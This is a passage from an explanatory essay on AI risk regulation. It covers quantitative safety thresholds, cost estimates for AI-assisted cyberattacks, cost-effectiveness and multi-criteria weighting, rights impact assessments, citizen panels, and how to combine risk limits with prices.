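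AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance because the developer described dangerous capabilities without stating the maximum risk it would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

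The most detailed attempt to supply them is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026, it estimates that unrestricted public access would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm a year. To keep that harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with unrestricted access.

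Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and none account for how AI helps defenders. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the figure would still be $30.7 billion. So, at least in their model, the case against unrestricted access holds even if the estimate of harm is much too high.

The $1 billion limit is less well justified. It comes from California's law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. It isn't based on what people would accept, and it ignores benefits, so a model that exceeds it fails even if it is worth $100 billion a year to the public. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues count casualties because converting them into dollars is contestable, but they find the evidence too thin to set a limit.

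The proposed trigger for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did this in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Auditors can check this trigger, but it is based on when models first gained a new capability rather than on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

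Developers can also weaken a threshold by changing what they compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that many developers measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's product or their own previous model. If each of ten releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, each may look acceptable, though together they add a full percentage point.

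### Cost per death prevented

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares options by their cost per unit of harm avoided. Suppose guarding model files costs $5 million per expected death prevented, testing for weapons knowledge costs $12 million, and outside audits cost $60 million. These ratios show that an agency should start with the model files, but they don't determine which of the measures are worth their cost.

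If the agency requires the first two measures and rejects the audits, it has valued preventing a death at between $12 million and $60 million. The agency could instead choose measures within a fixed budget, but then whoever set the budget has set the price. NICE, which recommends medicines to England's health service, calls its method cost-effectiveness analysis, but the threshold it used for many years, £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life, is a price.

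Comparing these ratios can still prevent waste. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that departments use more consistent values for preventing a death, and predicts that this will increase safety spending in some areas and reduce it in others. But the method handles only one kind of harm at a time, so it can't be used to choose between preventing one death and protecting 500 applicants from discrimination.

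### How weights become prices

Multi-criteria analysis can compare different harms. Officials score each option on several scales, give each scale a weight and add up the results. Suppose an agency is choosing between the full $2 billion AI rule and a $500 million version:

| | Weight | Scale from 0 to 100 points | Full rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented a year | 50% | 0 to 200 deaths | 150 deaths: 75 points | 110 deaths: 55 points |
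| Applicants protected a year | 20% | 0 to 10,000 people | 4,000 people: 40 points | 1,000 people: 10 points |
| Yearly cost | 30% | $4 billion to nothing | $2 billion: 50 points | $500 million: 87.5 points |
| **Weighted total** | | | **60.5** | **55.75** |

The full rule wins without anyone explicitly putting a dollar value on a death, but the weights imply one. Preventing one more death adds half a point on its scale, or 0.25 points after weighting, and spending another $1 billion subtracts 7.5 weighted points. The agency is therefore willing to spend about $33 million to prevent a death. By the same arithmetic, it will spend about $267,000 to protect an applicant, so it treats protecting 125 applicants as equal to preventing one death.

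The implied value of preventing a death can also change by accident. Suppose an official sets the cost scale to run from $2 billion to nothing, because no option costs more. The full rule then gets 0 points for cost and the cheaper rule gets 75. The totals become 45.5 and 52, so the cheaper rule ranks higher. The weights haven't changed, but the implied value has fallen to about $17 million.

Officials could leave money out of the scoring, but the scoring would still set an exchange rate between lives and applicants, which some people may find more offensive than a dollar value. They could also require every option to reach a minimum score for rights. Scoring is useful for showing which disagreements matter, as long as officials publish the exchange rates along with the weights.

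### Asking what could go wrong, and asking the public

The AI Act requires some organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must say who the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software does not have to do the assessment.

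The duty starts on December 2, 2027, along with the other postponed rules for such uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the changes also include "greater allowances" for these assessments.

An assessment of this kind can reveal a harm that nobody had considered, which a price can't do. But it doesn't determine how much risk is too much. A bank that finds its software turns down too many disabled applicants still has to decide how much to spend on fixing it, within whatever limits discrimination law sets. If it chooses a partial fix, it implicitly puts a price on the remaining harm.

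A panel of ordinary citizens could decide how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, because engineers shouldn't set those rates alone. It notes that no major jurisdiction has done this yet. A panel would have a better claim to speak for the people at risk than a company or a few experts would.

The panel's answer would still imply a price. Suppose it approves a model worth $1 billion a year that raises the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.05 percentage points. That is 50 expected deaths a year, or $20 million in benefits for each expected death. The panel's answer may also depend heavily on how the organizers present the question, as people's views on extinction did in the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite.

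Officials may not follow the panel either. In 2006, most members of NICE's former citizens' council wanted NICE to give special weight to rescuing people in immediate danger of death. NICE did not adopt the idea, because money spent on those patients would be unavailable for others. Both sides had a reasonable case. A government that sets up a panel on AI should say beforehand whether the panel's conclusions will be binding.

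### Combining prices with other rules

An agency can price what it can defend and give the remaining harms a table of their own. For the $2 billion AI rule, the priced effects leave a net cost of $1.7 billion a year. A second table of equal prominence could set out the rest:

| Unpriced benefit | What the agency knows | What would justify $1.7 billion on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Experts' median is 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with highly capable AI | A cut of 0.13 points |
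| Lower chance of extinction | Estimates run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 a year | A cut of 1 in 2.6 million |
| Fewer applicants rejected because of race | Audits suggest 4,000 a year | A value of $425,000 per applicant |

The first two entries in the last column use the standard dollar value of a death, but only to give readers a sense of scale. The agency's head could then be required to state in writing whether these benefits together are worth at least $1.7 billion. This statement would also put a price on the benefits, but a named official would be responsible for it and would have to make the same statement when repealing the rule. The weakness is that journalists and politicians may quote the $1.7 billion and ignore the second table.

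Another option is to use cost-benefit analysis only within limits it can't override, as British safety regulation does. Ziosi and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, companies must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive doesn't let companies use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or escape a legal duty.

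For hiring software, the limit would be the existing ban on discrimination, and the agency would use costs only to decide how much auditing to require. For an engineered epidemic, a government could forbid the release of any model that raises the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths by more than, say, 0.1 percentage points. Below that limit, it could apply the British multiplier of ten. A developer whose model added 0.01 percentage points, or ten expected deaths a year, would then have to spend up to $1.3 billion a year to remove the risk.

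Combining a limit with a price seems better than using either alone, because shareholders can't pay to exceed the limit and developers still have a reason to improve below it. But someone has to choose the 0.1 points, and experts may disagree about which side of the limit a model is on. Under the British rule, the company has to prove that it has done enough. If AI developers had the same burden, a model whose risk nobody could estimate would stay unreleased, whereas it would go on sale if the regulator had to prove the danger.
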